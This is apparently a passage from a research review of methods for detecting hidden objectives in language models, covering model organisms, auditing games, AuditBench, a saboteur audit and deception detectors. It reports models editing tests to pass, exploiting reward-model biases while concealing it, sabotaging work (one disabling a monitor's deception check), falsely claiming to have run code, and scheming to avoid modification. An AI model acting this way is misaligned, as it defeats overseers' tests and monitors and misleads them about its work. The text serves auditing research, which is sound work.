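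Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had rewarded gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for code that passed tests, and it learned to edit the tests. On short programming problems, it shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points, averaged over the three conflicts involving the grader, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

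### Did the finetuning change only beliefs?

Højmark and colleagues finetuned copies of o3 on documents to learn about the original. That works only if the documents changed the copies' beliefs but not their aims. The documents therefore describe what each authority rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, because a copy might imitate the behaviour it read about. The researchers also matched the two authorities' documents in number, length and tone.

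The finetuning seems to have done more than the researchers intended. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after finetuning on either set of documents, and the researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made it more honest in general. They measure the difference between the two copies, so an effect like this largely cancels out if it is equally strong in both, but not if it depends on which authority wanted honesty. They didn't compare the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated tasks, which might have revealed other changes.

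A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret. The models could usually state the new facts when asked directly, but they didn't always recall them during a task. A reward-seeking model that didn't recall what the grader rewarded would look like a model that wasn't seeking reward.

Even a large gap is evidence only about the kind of situation tested. A model may think about graders when it writes code, a common training task, but not when it chats. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence about o3 comes from one training run. Some authority the researchers didn't test may also have more influence than the grader.

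The experiment can count against the intended motive, but it can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that seeks reward to avoid modification, because both would follow the grader. Investigators might separate the two by trying to convince the model that its grades no longer affect its training, its release or anything else. A schemer would then have no reason to please the grader, but a model that wanted reward for its own sake still would.

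### Models with known objectives

To check whether a method gives the right answer, we need some models whose objectives we already know. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* asks of an audit of Claude Opus 4, "Did our audit catch everything?" The audit itself could not answer that. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown, and instead uses model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known objective or flaw.

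Researchers can also use model organisms to answer Hume's complaint that the Deity belongs to no known kind. We infer a second foot from a single footprint because we have met other people, and researchers can similarly learn about other models by making them.

Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Testing these models revealed a fault in the early version of the experiment, which produced about the same shift whichever authority the documents described. The version with conflicting authorities correctly identified all three targets on short programming problems, but on the other three sets of tasks the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

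The researchers blame the training of that model, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders, and other tests suggested that the user-pleasing model had learned its role least well. Their explanation is plausible, but it means they weren't certain of the right answer even for a model they had built.

### The hidden-objective audit

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a model on synthetic documents describing dozens of supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

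Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and did not find it.

The result suggests that access matters, but one team is too small a sample to show how much. The result also doesn't separate the value of access to the weights from the value of access to the training data. The documents described the biases in plain English, and developers can't expect to find such a clear description of a natural flaw in their own data.

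Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. They trained it on text about all the biases, then trained it to exploit all but five of them. It came to exploit those five more often as well. This would be surprising if it had learned only a separate habit for each bias, but a general aim of pleasing reward models explains it. Leaving out the five biases served much the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun, which showed which of two objectives explained the agent's behaviour.

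After training to conceal its objective, the rebuilt model almost never revealed it when asked, even when the automated questioner had been given information about the biases. In the original audit, asking the model to continue a description of an AI's strange behaviour revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of attempts. The same method almost never worked on the rebuilt model.

### Audits with known answers

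A method that works on one planted objective may fail on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess it, using one of two methods. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

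With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a helper model wrote many different fragments of text, which the model under investigation then continued. The type of training made a larger difference. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

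Every model in that benchmark has something to find, so the results don't show how often an investigator would accuse an innocent one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two innocent versions that had no such training. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to judge the five models.

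The auditor classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each innocent model less than 50%. One saboteur's fix for a crashing safety monitor was to make it stop looking for deception. The auditing agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, but obscured it by combining thousands of transcripts, many of which contained unrelated misbehaviour.

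Random guessing would classify all five models correctly one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but rests on very few cases. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide from an audit, and they sometimes wrote openly about their aim.

### Are planted objectives like natural ones?

Philo warned against assuming too confidently that what is true of frogs is true of people, and we might similarly doubt that a method for finding planted objectives will find natural ones. Researchers usually plant an objective by finetuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. An objective that developed over a long period of reinforcement learning may affect the model differently.

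Suppose one model in ten has a harmful hidden objective that arose naturally, and an audit correctly clears 90% of innocent models. If the audit also catches 90% of the harmful models, a model it clears has about a 1.2% chance of being harmful. If it catches only 20% of them, the chance is about 9%, barely below the original 10%. Researchers can't learn which detection rate applies by testing the audit on model organisms, whose objectives were planted, unless planted and natural objectives are about equally easy to find.

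Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make this objection about tools for detecting strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Checking such a tool requires examples that we can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they argue we don't have. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead on instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what they expect their opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a tool that detects its behaviour may not detect strategic deception.

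Many tests also cast the model as a character with a reason to lie. One made Gemini 2.5 Pro a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, and had the President ask whether there had been a breach. The model assured him that everything was safe and described its posture and steady voice. It may have been writing fiction without intending to deceive anyone.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that finetuning would avoid these problems, but concluded that it doesn't. Teaching a model to say false things may change what it says without giving it an intention to deceive. Training it on synthetic documents may fail to instil the intended belief, and checking whether it holds that belief is as hard as checking any other. If researchers also train it to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking. We can often work out what an animal believes because we can assume that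 it wants food, safety or a mate, but with a language model we may be unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. Højmark and colleagues likewise accept that their model organisms probably learned surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

There is direct evidence that the method used to plant a quirk in a model affects how easily it can be found. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food or bringing submarines into military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internal activity still revealed the quirk much more readily in some versions than in others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training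 data, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. Quirks a model learned by imitating another model were generally harder still to find.

Artificial models may also make these tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities, and that this damage can make the behaviour harder to find. Across 19 of the models with harmless quirks, a common method for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

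To make model organisms more realistic, Wang and colleagues suggest moving the finetuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{finetuned}}.$$

If $q$ is 0.7, for example, the model keeps 70% of each change that finetuning made. Researchers can look for a value of $q$ that preserves the planted behaviour while undoing much of the damage. The resulting model should be more like an ordinary one, but its objective may still differ from one that arose naturally.

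### Replies to the objection

Even unrealistic models can show that a method doesn't work. If an investigator can't find a crude planted objective, we have little reason to trust them to find a subtle one. Højmark and colleagues abandoned the first version of their experiment for this reason.

Researchers can also use models that acquired a flaw through reward, without copying examples of it. Redwood Research's cheating models, for example, learned to edit the tests because doing so was rewarded. They are still artificial, because the training made cheating easy, but they are closer to the natural case.

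Researchers can also test a method on natural behaviour already confirmed by other means. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this with a second kind of intervention in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained a model on blatant examples of a behaviour, but adjusted only a small random share of the parameters that finetuning would normally change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it from scratch.

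The researchers first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of attack failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved ones. But when the researchers adjusted 5% of the parameters, each misbehaving model learned general misbehaviour faster than its well-behaved counterpart.

They then studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Other researchers had discovered this through a large search for prompts, in which they found no sign of the model lashing out in anger or recommending hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, training on false claims about running code had 64% of the effect of normal finetuning. Training on either of the other two behaviours had no effect.

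To use the method, researchers have to guess which behaviour to look for and have something to compare the model with. The differences largely disappear if they adjust all the parameters. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also detects a tendency rather than a motive, so it doesn't explain why Qwen makes false claims about running code.

Smith and colleagues don't consider the problem hopeless either. They point out that biologists can recognise strategic deception in intelligent animals. One of their proposals would avoid labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled models would play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and one of them would have a lie detector. If the detector works, the model that has it should win more than half the time. Researchers would have to vary the game, because a detector might learn only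 which role gives a player reason to lie.

### What internal evidence adds

Experiments like that of Højmark and colleagues can show how a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs, whatever its internal workings. Examining those workings may suggest which hypotheses to test and show how the model arrives at its actions.

Sheshadri and colleagues examined the rebuilt hidden-objective model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features. One feature was active when the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places or by recommending a film, and also when it read the documents about reward models. This supports the idea that the model had connected its habits to a common source. However, the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the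 objective.

In AuditBench, a sparse autoencoder helped an agent discover that a model was secretly sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder drew the agent's attention to features about AI governance, which suggested a hypothesis that the agent confirmed by questioning the model about specific policies. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two other tools, which used a helper model to generate varied text without examining the model's internals.

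Across the benchmark, internal tools helped only with the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but lowered it by nearly 4 points with models that had the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often misused the tools' output. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. The poor results may therefore reflect the investigator's limitations as much as the information inside the network.

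Investigators can also intervene on a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which is evidence that it had been using the representation. This doesn't establish the model's objective, because a model whose only objective was to do the task well might use the grader's likely standards to infer what the task required.

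Finding no internal sign of an objective is weak evidence that the model doesn't have it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. The program may have no component that represents the attack, because its search for good moves can produce each instance separately. A model's deceptive behaviour might also lack a common internal cause. An experiment on the model's beliefs could then still reveal a pattern that inspecting its internal activity would miss.

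Internal evidence might help show why a model seeks reward. Suppose investigators found that a model represented its own future influence whenever it sided with the grader, and that it stopped doing so when they suppressed that representation. This would suggest that the model sought reward as a means to influence. The investigators would first have to check, on models built to have each motive, that they had correctly identified the representation.
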